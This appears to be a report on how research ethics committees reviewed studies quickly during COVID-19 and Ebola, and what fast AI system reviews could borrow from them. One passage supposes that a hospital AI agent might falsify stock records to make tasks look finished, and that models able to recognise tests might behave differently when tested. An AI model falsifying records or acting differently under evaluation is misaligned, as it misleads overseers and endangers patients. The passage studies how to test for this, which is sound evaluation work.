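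Like the Dutch, the British used ad hoc committees, online meetings and quick answers from applicants. A 30% fall in other applications also gave the Health Research Authority some of its spare capacity. But the Authority controlled entry to the fast track more firmly, which was sensible because a priority queue stops working if too many people join it. Under its *Fast track review guidance for COVID-19 studies* (2022), researchers contact the service before they submit, and a senior official or a delegate decides whether the study qualifies. Researchers must first check a list of approved studies to avoid repeating one. To keep the list useful, the Authority aimed to publish a summary of each new study within three days of approval, rather than after three months. By January 2022 it had restricted the fast track to studies that would produce results within a year and that covered transmission,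 vaccines, preventive or early treatments, or diagnostics.

Volunteers did most of the work. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Supporting research during a pandemic*, Andy Hall, who chaired a committee in Newcastle, counted 157 online committee meetings between 17 March and 15 May 2020. He warned against delaying urgent research over minor improvements, but insisted that participants still receive enough clear information to decide whether to take part. Some members missed meeting in person, which Hall thought mattered because informal conversation helps a committee work effectively as a team.

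In the rush to start COVID-19 studies, many British researchers dropped public involvement. Normally about 80% of applications describe how patients or other members of the public helped to plan or run the study. For urgent COVID-19 studies in March and April 2020 the figure was 22%, according to the Health Research Authority's *Public involvement in a pandemic* (2021). Lack of time accounted for half of the explanations researchers gave. Yet patient groups had moved online and were ready to help, and people stuck at home often had more time than before. In May the Authority began matching researchers with these groups, and by August the figure was 85%. The matching service was not the only influence, but the recovery suggests that public involvement was possible even on the fast timetable.

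### How RECOVERY started in nine days

RECOVERY was a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investigators began drafting the study plan on 9 March 2020, submitted it on 13 March, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. The Health Research Authority's *RECOVERY trial* dates the ethics committee's approval to 17 March, so the review took four days, including a weekend. Oxford Population Health, the university department that helped run the trial, counts nine days from conception to launch.

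The trial's design gave reviewers relatively little to worry about. It began with drugs whose side effects doctors already knew. It had one main outcome, whether the patient died within 28 days, and took most of its other data from records that hospitals already kept. The patient information sheet was two pages long. Enrolling someone took about five minutes once they had consented, and the treatments fitted into ordinary care. A committee can read a plan this simple in an evening and still have time to look for mistakes.

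The idea behind this simplicity was decades old, so the investigators, who had to write a plan in a few days, did not have to invent a new kind of trial. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the idea to ISIS-2, a 1980s heart attack trial whose organisers kept the work of enrolling patients to a minimum so that busy hospitals could take part.

Simplicity also made the trial easy to extend. The Cambridge East Research Ethics Committee (2020) received a request on 20 March to add every National Health Service organisation that might admit COVID-19 patients, and sent its confirmation on 23 March. Two months into the trial, RECOVERY had enrolled more than 10,000 patients in 176 hospitals. The investigators could add new treatments to the same plan, so reviewers did not have to start again for each one.

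An independent committee monitored the results from an early stage, which made a quick approval less dangerous. It first met on 31 March, when the trial had enrolled 151 patients, and then met every two weeks. Such committees usually meet every six to twelve months. Treatment still began twelve days before the first meeting, a risk that was easier to accept with familiar drugs than it would have been with new ones.

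Fast approval took more than a good plan. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that REMAP-CAP, another large COVID-19 trial, won approval in Britain as fast as RECOVERY did, but took about three months on average to win it across European Union countries. The trial was the same, so the approval systems probably explain most of the difference. In Britain, the chief medical officers had declared RECOVERY a national priority, and its staff worked around the clock. One of its organisers said in May 2020 that they could not have kept up that pace for long.

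### Kenya and the rest of Africa

Kenyan committees tried several of the same measures and saved less time. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* (Hinga, Jeena and colleagues, 2022) examines a large research programme whose plans need approval from a national-level committee. For ten new COVID-19 studies, the median wait for the committee's first response was 19 days, well below the usual two months but above its own target of 14 days. Final approval took a median of 83 days, compared with about four months before the pandemic.

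The applicants caused much of the delay. They took a median of 24 days to answer each round of comments, while the committee took 17 days to respond to a revised plan. This fits the Dutch evidence that a fast committee is not enough for a fast approval. The applicants may have needed the time, because reviewers were raising new problems, such as how to obtain informed consent without meeting the participant and who would pay for quarantine after a positive test.

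The committee closed at the first lockdown, had no working online system, and took about three months to issue guidance on pandemic research. The government added new permits, partly because remarks by French doctors had made Kenyans fear exploitative trials. To reassure the public, the committee at first assigned ten reviewers to each clinical trial, though three were enough later. More reviewers may catch more faults, but each adds another set of comments to collect and reconcile.

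An attempt at joint review went badly for one vaccine trial, which took about four months to approve. The researchers submitted it to several bodies at once, expecting this to be faster than going to each in turn. But the bodies still decided separately and at different speeds, so by the time one commented on the plan, the researchers had already revised it for another. Submitting to several committees at once saves time only if they also agree on a common set of comments.

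A second Kenyan study, *The impact of Covid-19 pandemic on the research portfolio* (Kebenei, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2024), covered a wider range of research. It examined 198 studies that the Kenya Medical Research Institute's ethics unit approved. The median time to approval fell from 89 days in the six months before the pandemic to 67 in the six months after it began, and to 55.5 for studies on the quick track. The unit managed this without extra staff, mainly by replacing paper files and physical meetings with email and video calls. In both periods, about half of the studies needed revision before approval. Kebenei and colleagues, who include members of the unit, take this as a sign that review remained robust. It suggests that reviewers were still reading critically, but it doesn't show whether they found the same serious faults.

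Elsewhere in Africa, review times varied widely. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* (Orievulu, Hinga and colleagues, 2024) found only nine papers on the subject. During the Ebola outbreak, Médecins Sans Frontières' board took more than 30 days from first request to final approval, compared with six working days for the WHO committee. An Ebola vaccine trial in Liberia obtained all its approvals in under 30 days, and a treatment trial in Guinea took 55. Not all of these figures are directly comparable, because the WHO's covers one committee and the trials needed approval from several. The Guinean trial involved 17 institutions, and the committees reviewing it, in Africa and Europe, had somewhat different requirements.

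Local committees could be quick even under heavy strain. *EBOVAC-Salone* (Mooney, Smout and colleagues, 2018) describes how the authorities in Sierra Leone completed most Ebola-related reviews within a month despite a steep rise in applications. But quick review did not guarantee useful research. One team planned to test a vaccine on about 800,000 people but had to abandon the design before approval because the epidemic was fading too fast to show whether the vaccine worked.

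### What an AI review could copy

An ethics committee mostly reads a plan, while reviewers of a frontier model also have to run experiments on it. Better administration will therefore save a smaller share of the time in an AI review than in an ethics review, and online meetings will save almost none, because AI reviewers already meet online.

Giving urgent reviews priority is easier to copy. An outside evaluator with three models to test can put two aside for a few days, and a company can run the urgent tests first on its computers. But somebody other than the developer should decide what counts as urgent, as in Britain. AI reviewers should also expect less spare capacity than the ethics committees had. The pandemic reduced ordinary medical research, but an AI emergency might give rival companies more reason to launch models. It would help if evaluators agreed beforehand which work to postpone,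 and for how long.

The developer's delays deserve as much attention as the reviewers'. If a company wants a decision in three days but takes a day to answer each of two questions, its replies take up most of the review. It can instead have its engineers answer within an hour, at night if necessary, and set up the evaluators' accounts before the three days begin.

Several of the African papers recommend that committees review a generic study plan between outbreaks, which researchers then adapt when one begins. The closest equivalent for AI is a test suite prepared in advance. Before a crisis, AI reviewers could agree on which tests they will run on, say, a hospital triage tool, and which results would stop its deployment. They could also try the tests on older systems to learn what normal results look like. In an emergency they would spend their time on surprising results instead of arguing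 about methods, and a hurried official would find it harder to weaken the standard. But a prepared suite covers only the dangers that its designers foresaw. A generic plan written in 2018 would probably have missed the Kenyan questions about remote consent and quarantine costs. Reviewers should therefore reserve some of the available hours for tests they devise during the emergency for the specific system under review.

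Documents for an AI review could also arrive in stages. On the first day reviewers need the planned use, the list of users, the safeguards, any earlier test results and access to the model. A polished public report can wait. As with the Dutch committees, anything that bears on the decision should arrive before final approval. The model can also change while documents are arriving, and reviewers would then be commenting on different versions, as happened in Kenya. All the reviewers should test the same checkpoint, and if the developer changes it, they should repeat every test that the change might affect.

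Keeping reviewers on call is the most expensive of these measures, and Britain has tried something similar outside a crisis. The Health Research Authority's *Ethics Review Programme update* (2021) describes a pilot in which a dedicated fast-track committee had a paid chair, its own staff, and members drawn from a larger panel. For AI, a similar panel would need contracts, security checks and computer access in place before anyone called on it. It would also need more than one expert in each important field. RECOVERY's monitoring committee was larger than usual partly in case members fell ill.

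Between January and October 2021, the median approval time was 14 days on the new fast track and 28 days for an ordinary full committee, according to the Health Research Authority. The fast track took half as long, whereas the pandemic service had cut approval times by about 90%. The two comparisons cover different studies and stages of approval, but the smaller reduction is probably the safer guide for AI, because much of the extra speed in 2020 came from volunteers having few other commitments and from other research having stopped.

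## What reviewers kept, postponed and gave up under pressure

Committees saved most of their time by cutting out waiting, so their speed doesn't show what they did with the remaining days. The fullest account of that is *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* (Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues, 2017). It describes what the WHO's ethics committee asked for and what it settled for when it reviewed 24 new study plans and 22 amendments during the Ebola outbreak. Most of its authors worked at the WHO, so this is an insiders' record, but it is fairly open about the compromises.

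The committee's six-day average covers only its first decision, which took 5.8 working days for new studies. The WHO officer responsible for the study then took 6.9 days to answer the committee's comments, and the committee took another 5.7 to approve the revised plan. Final approval came after 15 working days on average, or about three weeks. The stages add up to more than 15 days, presumably because some studies won approval at once. Three weeks is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 days or more that Médecins Sans Frontières' board needed.

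The committee refused one study, a retrospective look at risk factors for death among Ebola patients in Conakry, Guinea, then approved it after the researchers resubmitted it. Reviewing past cases puts patients in little physical danger, so the refusal is better evidence that the committee was willing to refuse a study than that it could catch a dangerous trial.

### The checks the committee kept

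The committee still weighed the risks of each study against its benefits. This was difficult because Ebola killed between 40% and 100% of patients, depending on the place and the month, and a drug that is worth the risk at 90% mortality may not be at 40%. Before approving a trial, the committee wanted an independent scientific body to have recommended the drug or vaccine and its dose. Sometimes the reports from these bodies left the committee unsure that they had considered all the relevant safety data, so it asked for confirmation or for the data themselves, and accepted the delay.

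The committee also looked closely at consent. Patients in the treatment centres were extremely ill and isolated, and heard about the research from staff in protective suits who had little time to talk. Many probably saw the trial as their only chance of survival, which makes it hard to call their agreement voluntary. The committee suggested shorter, simpler consent documents and discussing the research with people while they waited for their test results, before they went into isolation. It waived consent for two studies that used anonymised patient records, partly because some of the patients had died.

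The committee checked how each sponsor would monitor its trial, although the usual monitoring methods were not feasible inside the treatment centres. It also read the monitoring reports and once asked for an extra independent visit.

The committee's review of a large vaccine trial in Guinea shows how these checks worked together. The researchers identified the contacts of each new Ebola patient as a "ring" and chose at random whether to vaccinate the ring immediately or 21 days later. The committee accepted the delay because the contacts were at risk but not known to be infected, and because comparing the two groups would show whether the vaccine worked. It worried that people in the delayed rings might not understand that they would spend three weeks unprotected, so it asked for a strong plan to explain the trial to the community.

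It is harder to say whether the committee kept or gave up its standards for study design. None of the drug trials it saw assigned patients to treatment at random. Two compared treated patients with earlier ones, and another compared them with patients who arrived when supplies had run short. The committee judged these designs valid, and many doctors agreed that withholding a possible treatment from dying people would be wrong. But suppose that 70% of earlier patients died, better nursing has since cut that to 50%, and the new drug does nothing. Compared with earlier patients, the drug would appear to save 20 people in every 100. Supporters of randomised trials would say that the committee had given up a core part of the science, while the committee thought it was applying the usual standard in an unusual situation.

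### Approval on a promise

The committee postponed agreements about blood and other samples. Researchers planned to collect samples in 13 of the 24 new studies, and in eight to keep what was left over for future work. The agreements would cover who owned the samples, who could use them and whether the affected countries would share in the results. Such agreements take a long time to negotiate, and the international sample bank that experts were discussing did not yet exist. The committee asked for clarification, but because of the urgency it approved studies once the researchers had committed to making the arrangements later.

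The wider history of Ebola samples suggests that this was risky. *WHO First Consultation on Ebola Biobanking* (WHO, 2015) reported that as the outbreak wound down, officials still had to decide quickly what would happen to thousands of samples. In *Regulator experiences of trials during Ebola epidemics* (Kasonia, Baiden and colleagues, 2025), a Guinean participant said that the country had no law on transferring samples and that all research samples had gone abroad, leaving local researchers with none. The paper also cites an estimate that about 80,000 specimens left the affected region and that nobody knows exactly where they are. A press investigation summarised in African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* found that researchers had exported patients' blood without asking them, and that some foreign laboratories didn't respond when governments asserted ownership.

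Many of these samples came from outside the studies that the WHO committee approved, so they don't show that its researchers broke their promises. Some arrangements turned out better. Sierra Leone's health ministry still owns a British collection of about 9,955 samples left over from routine testing in the country, according to Public Health England's *Call for Research Applications to the PHE-MOHS Ebola Biobank*. But a country has much less bargaining power once its samples are stored abroad. The committee could have let researchers collect and store samples immediately while forbidding them to export any until the agreement was signed. That might have been difficult where local laboratories were scarce, but it would have postponed the agreement without the country losing control of its samples.

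### What the committee asked for and did not get

In earlier outbreaks, Ebola killed around 90% of pregnant women who caught it and nearly all of their babies, and among children it was deadliest for those aged four and under. Yet the trials usually excluded both groups. The committee systematically asked researchers to include them unless data showed the treatment was likely to be more dangerous than ordinary care. When researchers neither complied nor produced such data, the committee didn't insist. It suspected that some of the exclusions were due to legal worries, and it preferred a trial that could start immediately and help most people to a later one that might help everyone.

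This choice may have been right for any single trial, since a month's argument with a sponsor's lawyers could have led to deaths. But repeating it across trials left doctors with little evidence about how to treat pregnant women and children in the next outbreak. Schopper, Ravinetto and colleagues (2016), in *Research ethics governance in times of Ebola*, report that Médecins Sans Frontières' board met the same problem when it reviewed 27 Ebola studies, and also found that policies on blood samples were missing. A sponsor has little reason to accept one committee's request if other committees will also drop the request when it refuses.

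The other loss was lay membership. The full committee of 27 included a lay person, but its Ebola subcommittee had none. The subcommittee's members were volunteers who knew about drug trials, infectious disease, epidemiology or social science and could attend at short notice. The Dutch subcommittee described earlier kept a lay member and worked just as quickly. The omission probably mattered, because one of the most common faults the WHO committee found was participant information written in scientific and legal jargon. Experts can spot jargon but are poor judges of what a frightened person without their training will understand.

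### Why most of the delay came from the applications

Most of the problems that prevented immediate approval were unrelated to Ebola. Some applications left out the number of participants, gave contradictory rules about who could join, or didn't explain what local researchers would do. Teams testing the same vaccine at the same stage used different standards for recording side effects and asked women to use contraception for different lengths of time. If one document excludes people with liver disease and another doesn't, reviewers have to ask the researchers which is right and wait for an answer. Replies took nearly seven working days on average, longer than the committee's first review.

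Committees elsewhere had the same experience. Pakistan's national committee promised a response within 72 hours and missed that target for only one of 55 COVID-19 proposals (Shekhani, Iqbal and Jafarey, 2021, *Adapting the ethical review process for COVID-19 research*). But it approved only three at the first review, and exchanges with the applicants usually took another three to four weeks. One reviewer complained of spending more time repairing the science than on the ethics. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kasonia and colleagues were told that some Ebola applications failed to meet the most basic ethical requirements, so researchers had to rewrite them during the outbreak.

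American committees also mostly found routine faults. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) examined documents for 194 COVID-19 studies at six institutions. For 150 of them, the documents were simple approval letters. Of the other 44, 42 had ordinary defects such as missing attachments or incomplete staff lists, and 15 raised at least one general ethical concern. Although the emergency gave reviewers many more applications to read, only one of these studies raised an ethical concern specific to COVID-19.

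Alirol and colleagues recommend that someone who didn't write the application check it before submission, and that researchers test the information sheet on people like those who will read it. These checks take the applicant a day or so and may save more than a week. They also propose a joint safety committee for all trials of the same product, so that each trial's reviewers know what the others have found.

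They say that they "did not identify shortcuts" to doing the job conscientiously, meaning that the committee examined Ebola studies as thoroughly as any others and considered the same kinds of issues. This is believable because the checks depend on one another. Reviewers can't judge whether consent is adequate without knowing the risks, and they can't judge the risks without the dose and safety data. But the claim is truer of the questions the committee asked than of the answers it accepted. It asked about pregnant women every time and still approved trials that excluded them without good reason. Officials who describe a fast review as "full" should say whether reviewers resolved every issue or only raised them.

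### How much the other evidence can show

The broadest evidence on reviewing under pressure is a survey by Salamanca-Buentello, Katz and colleagues (2024), *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic*. It covered 203 ethics committee chairs or their delegates in 48 countries, including 93 people in Britain, between October 2022 and February 2023. Most said reviews had taken less than three weeks, though 78% said their committees had received no additional support. In poorer countries, a third of respondents said their committees seldom had a quorum.

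Pressure from outside was also more common in poorer countries, where 34% of respondents reported it, compared with 14% in rich ones. Most often, the pressure was to rush a study through. One committee resisted its government over a vaccine trial that would have given some participants a placebo when six vaccines already had emergency authorisation. In Pakistan, a senior reviewer received calls from the highest levels of government. People in the Congo told Kasonia and colleagues that committees there couldn't overrule politicians and sometimes favoured sponsors who paid for field visits. Some applicants saw approval as a formality and started their studies before asking for it.

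Taylor and colleagues measured how quickly American institutions reviewed COVID-19 studies in the spring of 2020, but they say that they did not evaluate the quality of the reviews. Eleven institutions reported on 822 studies. Full committees took an average of about 16 days to review a study, compared with about 40 in an earlier survey of American committees. Processing studies exempt from committee review took about 11 days, only slightly less than before. More than half of the studies were exempt, and only 5% went to a full committee. This sorting probably explains part of the speed, because it let the committees concentrate on about 40 difficult studies. Only 14 of the 32 institutions approached took part, all of them from a network of leaders in the field.

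Kasonia and colleagues also relied on recollection, drawing on a 2022 workshop with 39 people from Guinea and Sierra Leone and 2021 interviews with 32 people in the Congo. Their findings agree with the WHO committee's on many points, but they used that committee's recommendations as the framework for their analysis, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Orievulu and colleagues found nine papers in their search for work on emergency review in Africa, and six were discussion papers.

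None of these studies measured harm to participants. Nobody compared injuries or deaths in quickly reviewed trials with those in trials that had an ordinary review, and a fair comparison would be hard because the patients and drugs differ so much. The record supports only the conclusion that committees working fast kept finding faults and demanding changes. We don't know how many serious faults they missed. One Pakistani reviewer admitted reviewing proposals less thoroughly than they would have liked, and others may have done the same without saying so.

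### Core and deferrable checks

The Ebola record suggests dividing checks into core and deferrable ones. Reviewers must finish a core check before approval, because the harm it guards against can't be undone. They can finish a deferrable check after approval, by a set date, without exposing anyone to serious harm in the meantime. Checking the safety data behind a drug's dose is core, since an overdose can be fatal. National paperwork for a trial that runs in several countries is usually deferrable, and Portugal let researchers add it later during COVID-19, according to *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies*. An agreement covering samples can wait while they remain in the country, but reviewers must check it before anyone sends them abroad.

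American guidance draws a similar line. *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010), from the US health department (HHS), allows a committee to approve a study with conditions only if, assuming the researcher meets them, the committee can already make every judgement that approval requires. Suppose reviewers worry that aspirin will make participants bleed. If they don't know whether the study excludes people who have recently taken it, they can't assess the risk and must withhold approval. But they can approve the study on the condition that the researcher excludes anyone who has taken aspirin in the past 14 days, and an administrator can confirm the new wording.

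This rule is easy to break in a hurry. HHS found that one committee had frequently approved studies on the condition that researchers make substantial changes. The committee needed to see those changes before it could judge the studies, but it did not review the studies again. The American rule is also stricter than deferral, because no work with participants may begin until somebody confirms that the researcher has met the conditions.

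The guidance allows a committee to approve part of a study. If researchers want to enrol adults, children and pregnant women but have justified enrolment only for adults who aren't pregnant, the committee can let them start with that group, provided the smaller study is worthwhile by itself. The WHO committee might have done something similar by approving the adult trial immediately and setting a deadline for the sponsor to produce a plan or data on pregnant women. Some sponsors would still have refused, but they would have had to do so openly.

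Reviewers of AI systems could divide their checks the same way, for example before a hospital starts using a new system built on a frontier model.

| Check | Core or deferrable | Reason, or limit until it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model gives serious help with making biological weapons | Core | Nobody can take the help back |
| Whether the system ranks past patients correctly | Core | A wrong ranking could kill someone on the first day |
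| Whether staff can switch the system off and work without it | Core | Deferring anything else depends on being able to stop |
| Accuracy in a second language | Deferrable | Staff use only the tested language |
| Who may reuse the data that the system collects | Deferrable | The data stay in the hospital, and nobody trains a model on them |
| A polished public report | Deferrable | Reviewers already have the findings |

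The limits in the last column are part of the decision. If the hospital turns on the second language anyway, that check becomes core again.

### A slow test for a rare danger

Some checks are both important and slow. Suppose the hospital also wants an AI agent to manage its drug stocks, and reviewers fear that it will very occasionally falsify a record to make a task look finished. If they run *n* independent tests and see no failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean tests. (By the same rule, a vaccine trial with 3,000 people and no case of a particular harm can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000.)

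If each test takes half an hour and the reviewers can run 200 at once, 30,000 tests take 75 hours. In one day they can finish 9,600, which is enough to rule out only falsification rates above one in 3,200. If the agent starts work after that first day and handles 500 tasks a day, it will complete about 1,000 before all 30,000 tests are done. At the highest rate not yet ruled out, it would falsify about 0.3 records on average, with roughly a one-in-four chance of falsifying at least one.

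Whether the rest of the testing can wait depends on how much harm a falsified record could cause. It can wait if a pharmacist counts the stock every evening and corrects mistakes before they affect anyone, but it has to be done before deployment if the agent can cancel an order for a drug that a patient needs that night. The hospital can reduce what must be tested first by letting the agent only suggest orders and having a person approve them. Reviewers who lack time for a test should therefore ask whether a narrower use would make it safe to finish the test later.

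The number of tasks can also change whether the full test is core. If a company releases the same agent to the public and people give it ten million tasks over those two days, the same rate would produce about 3,000 falsified records. Few companies could find and correct them all, so the full test is core for a general release, even in an emergency.

The arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in both. Neither is certain, particularly for models that can recognise a test. Reviewers can partly make up for this by concentrating on situations where a model has the most reason to falsify a record, such as an impossible deadline, instead of sampling ordinary tasks.

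### Will anyone finish the deferred checks?

One objection to deferring checks is that they never get done. The developer answers reviewers' questions quickly while it needs their approval. Once approved, it has less reason to answer, and the reviewers have moved on to the next urgent case. Stopping a service that people now use also feels much more drastic than never starting it.

The outbreak record gives this objection some support. In the international survey, only 32 of 133 respondents said their committees had formally evaluated their pandemic changes to procedures, although most wanted to keep many of the changes permanently. The committees had deferred this check on their own work, and most still hadn't done it about two years later. A Guinean participant also recalled that vaccine trials approved earlier had kept their placebo groups even after other people facing the same risk began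 receiving Ebola vaccines outside the trials. A fixed date for a second review might have forced someone to reconsider the placebo groups.

A due date with automatic expiry, like the one ethics committees already put on their approvals, means that the system stops unless the developer finishes the check and somebody confirms the result. Without one, the system keeps running until somebody acts to stop it, which may not happen when everybody is busy. Automatic expiry also gives the developer a reason to finish on time, and reviewers don't have to argue again for a condition that everyone accepted at the start.

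Expiry fails if extensions are easy to get. A developer may report on the last day that the tests need another month, and a hospital that has come to rely on the system will support the request. An extension should require a new decision, with written reasons, from somebody other than the developer. Reviewers can also make expiry less drastic, so that they are more willing to let it happen. The HHS guidance describes studies in which people already enrolled may continue but nobody new may join until the researcher meets a condition. Similarly, wards already using an AI system could keep using it while new wards are barred until the missing check is done, provided that the check doesn't concern a serious danger to patients in the current wards.

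Before approving a system, reviewers should also write down what would happen if the deferred check failed. If they can't describe how the hospital would withdraw the system and repair the damage, the check is a core one and should not be deferred. Setting an expiry date won't let the hospital recover a blood sample that has left the country or a model that strangers have downloaded.

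## Outbreak approvals that failed, and how the failures came to light

Committees working quickly found many faults in the documents they read, but they could not detect problems that those documents didn't show. In several of the worst failures of the COVID-19 period, researchers did something other than what they had described, officials skipped the review, or nobody compared one study with the next.

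### One approval number on 258 papers

In March 2020 the IHU Méditerranée Infection, a large infectious-disease institute in Marseille, published a small study that did much to popularise hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The controversy led outsiders to read the institute's other work, and some of them noticed that one ethics approval number, 09-022, kept appearing. *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* (Frank, Florens and colleagues, 2023) reports a Google Scholar search that found the number in 248 papers from 2009 to 2021. The papers used stool, urine, vaginal secretions and samples taken during surgery. The participants included children and healthy volunteers, in countries including France, Gabon and Saudi Arabia.

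Researchers may legitimately reuse an approval, since one approved study can produce several papers. Whether the reuse of 09-022 was legitimate depended on what it allowed, and in 2023 the investigators had only an outline of it. They later obtained the full document, as Frank, Bik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance*. It dates from December 2009, covers growing bacteria from stool samples that a Marseille hospital laboratory already held, and excludes collecting new samples for research. By April 2026 the approval number had appeared in 258 papers. At least 235 of them described work that the approval could not cover, eight were too vague to judge, and 15 might have fitted.

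French law requires an independent regional committee to approve research that takes samples or gives treatment beyond ordinary care. The institute instead relied on its own six-member committee for many studies. Government inspectors found that the members either were close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. They also found that the committee's form included neither the study plan nor the patients' condition, and without the plan reviewers can't identify a dangerous design, even with more time.

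Some of the mismatched approvals concerned the pandemic. In January 2020, before the institute had begun to study hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, the committee approved a study of why patients medicate themselves. The institute later cited that approval in a paper on treating 80 COVID-19 patients with the drug and an antibiotic. In another case, the committee properly required researchers who wanted rectal and vaginal swabs from the institute's own students to get an independent committee's approval first. According to the French medicines regulator, which halted the study in 2022, the researchers never got that approval, and the version of the document that the institute gave to inspectors lacked the condition.

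Frank and colleagues eventually examined 2,674 of the institute's publications and had concerns about 853, including 343 that mentioned no ethics approval. They obtained 23 of the 68 approvals that these papers cited. The 23 documents corresponded to 374 papers, and the investigators found that more than three-quarters of these went beyond their approval, though they give two counts, 283 and 304.

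Outsiders took almost twelve years to notice the problem. Elisabeth Bik, a scientist who looks for errors in published research, raised it publicly in August 2021. The investigators then wrote to 85 journals, but only 19 had replied by the time of their first paper. To get the approvals, they had to ask the institute, wait a month, and appeal to France's commission on access to public documents. Even after the commission ruled in their favour, the institute withheld some of the approvals. By April 2026, journals had retracted 64 papers and attached formal warnings to another 270. The hydroxychloroquine study was not retracted until December 2024, after other works had cited it thousands of times.

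Frank and colleagues are open critics of the institute and worked mostly from published descriptions, which can be incomplete. They dropped 18 papers after editors cleared them. Many of the remaining papers involve procedures with little physical risk, such as collecting stool, and nobody has measured whether participants came to harm. But official findings support the main charge. Aix-Marseille University commissioned a report on eight of the papers. The report found that seven broke French law and the eighth cited the wrong ethics decision. Journals have retracted all eight. By contrast, one of the university's ethics committees looked at 269 papers and saw possible problems in two.

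The suspect papers go back to 1994, so haste can't explain them. If anything, the pandemic helped expose an old problem, because before 2020 few people outside microbiology had reason to read these papers closely.

### A Brazilian trial that outgrew its approval

Proxalutamide is an experimental cancer drug that blocks male hormones. On 10 January 2021 Brazil's national ethics commission, Conep, received a plan to test it on patients in hospital with COVID-19. Conep approved the fourth version of the plan 17 days later, according to slides that its coordinator, Venancio (2021), presented to the Brazilian Congress. The approval was for 294 patients. The application listed only one site, a clinic in Brasília belonging to the researcher in charge, the endocrinologist Flávio Cadegiani, and stated that the trial would not involve several centres.

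*Final Results of a Randomized, Placebo-Controlled, Two-Arm, Parallel Clinical Trial of Proxalutamide*, the researchers' own report, lists 11 hospitals in nine cities as trial sites, none of them in Brasília. The trial enrolled 645 people, 317 on the drug and 328 on placebo, according to *Direito de resposta* (2021), a reply that Cadegiani's side sent to the news site Congresso em Foco. The commission also found that, unlike the approved consent form, the one used at one hospital left out important information about risks and participants' rights. It also left out a promise to provide contraception, although nobody knew what the drug might do to a foetus.

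Anyone who had the approval could have seen from the first published results that the trial had enrolled too many patients. European Pharmaceutical Review reported the drug company's claim that, at 12 sites in the state of Amazonas, 11 patients (3.7%) had died in the treatment group and 141 (47.6%) in the control group. Dividing the deaths by the percentages gives about 297 and 296 patients, so this part of the trial alone had twice the approved number. The company was also claiming a 92% cut in deaths, which was hard to believe. In Reuters' *The man behind Brazil’s search for miracle COVID-19 cures*, a Brazilian trial researcher compared the effect with that of dexamethasone, a steroid that cuts deaths in severe cases by up to a third.

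The trial's monitors should have intervened well before then. If patients had died at the reported rates from the start, there would have been about two deaths on the drug and 24 on placebo among the first 100 patients, 50 in each group. If the drug did nothing, a gap that large in its favour would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a million. Either the gap was real and the researchers had no excuse for giving anyone else a placebo, or something was badly wrong with the data, so the monitors needed to pause the trial and investigate. Sociedade Brasileira de Bioética (2021), Brazil's bioethics society, made much the same argument in a joint statement with other health groups, and said that nobody had unblinded the trial while it was running. The monitors were also hardly independent. Venancio reports that someone on the sponsor's research staff had signed documents for the monitoring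 committee.

The commission caught the problem because the researcher wrote to it on 26 April, asking to raise the number of patients to 588 and add more centres. The bioethics society says the study was already over by then. The commission refused, asked for documents, and suspended the trial on 13 May, 106 days after approving it. It ended the trial permanently on 2 September and went to prosecutors the next day. These decisions established that something had gone wrong but probably came too late to protect many patients.

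The local outlet Matinal, helped by a patient, revealed that a military police hospital in Porto Alegre had used proxalutamide without authorisation, according to The Brazilian Report (2021). Inquiries from prosecutors in the same state then led the drug regulator, Anvisa, to examine its import records. *Audiência Pública*, a presentation for the regulator (Cerqueira, 2021), reports that officials had let in 58,904 tablets of proxalutamide and placebo in 27 consignments. Conep said it had approved two studies of the drug, for 260 and 294 patients, or about 106 tablets for each person. Anvisa concluded that this was more than the studies needed. It had required an ethics approval with the import paperwork but had not assessed the study plans, because the research was not meant to support an application to sell the drug. An official who added up the consignments in March might have stopped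 the trial before Conep did.

Cadegiani disputes the findings. His press office argues in Congresso em Foco's *Conep vai à Justiça por estudo com proxalutamida sem autorização* that the approval covered hospitals in Brazil generally and required no further permission to use any particular one. That is hard to reconcile with the application form. He also says all the deaths were in the placebo group, according to Congresso em Foco's *Unesco foi induzida ao erro, afirma autor de estudo com proxalutamida*, although the company had reported 11 among treated patients. The number of deaths the researchers reported to the commission also changed, from 170 to 178 and then to 200.

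*Research ethics in times of pandemic* (2023), an academic analysis of the trial, calls it scientific fraud. The commission's finding is narrower and easier to defend. Because the researcher wouldn't hand over the records showing who had received which tablets, the commission could not establish what caused the deaths or rule out that the drug had killed some of the patients.

A slower committee would have read the same false answer on the same form. A call in February to the hospitals using the drug would have revealed the problem, but the approved plan didn't name them, so someone else would have had to tell the commission which hospitals they were. President Bolsonaro promoted proxalutamide, as Retraction Watch's *Researcher attacks journal for retracting his paper on COVID-19 drug* (2022) notes, but the commission stopped the study even though it is linked to the health ministry.

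### The hydroxychloroquine authorisation

American officials reviewed hydroxychloroquine much faster. On 28 March 2020 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops and buys medicines for emergencies, asked the FDA to authorise it and the related drug chloroquine for COVID-19. FDA's *Memorandum Explaining Basis for Revocation of Emergency Use Authorization* records that the agency authorised both the same day. The FDA judged that the drugs might be effective and that their benefits outweighed their risks. On 15 June, 79 days later, it withdrew the authorisation at BARDA's request.

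Clyburn (2021), the congressman who led a House investigation of the pandemic response, wrote that a senior FDA official had warned the agency's commissioner directly about the decision soon after it was made. Rick Bright, who had run BARDA, objected that some of the imported tablets came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The government had moved him to another agency, and he was trying to get his job back, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). The FDA replied that it had tested samples and found them up to standard.

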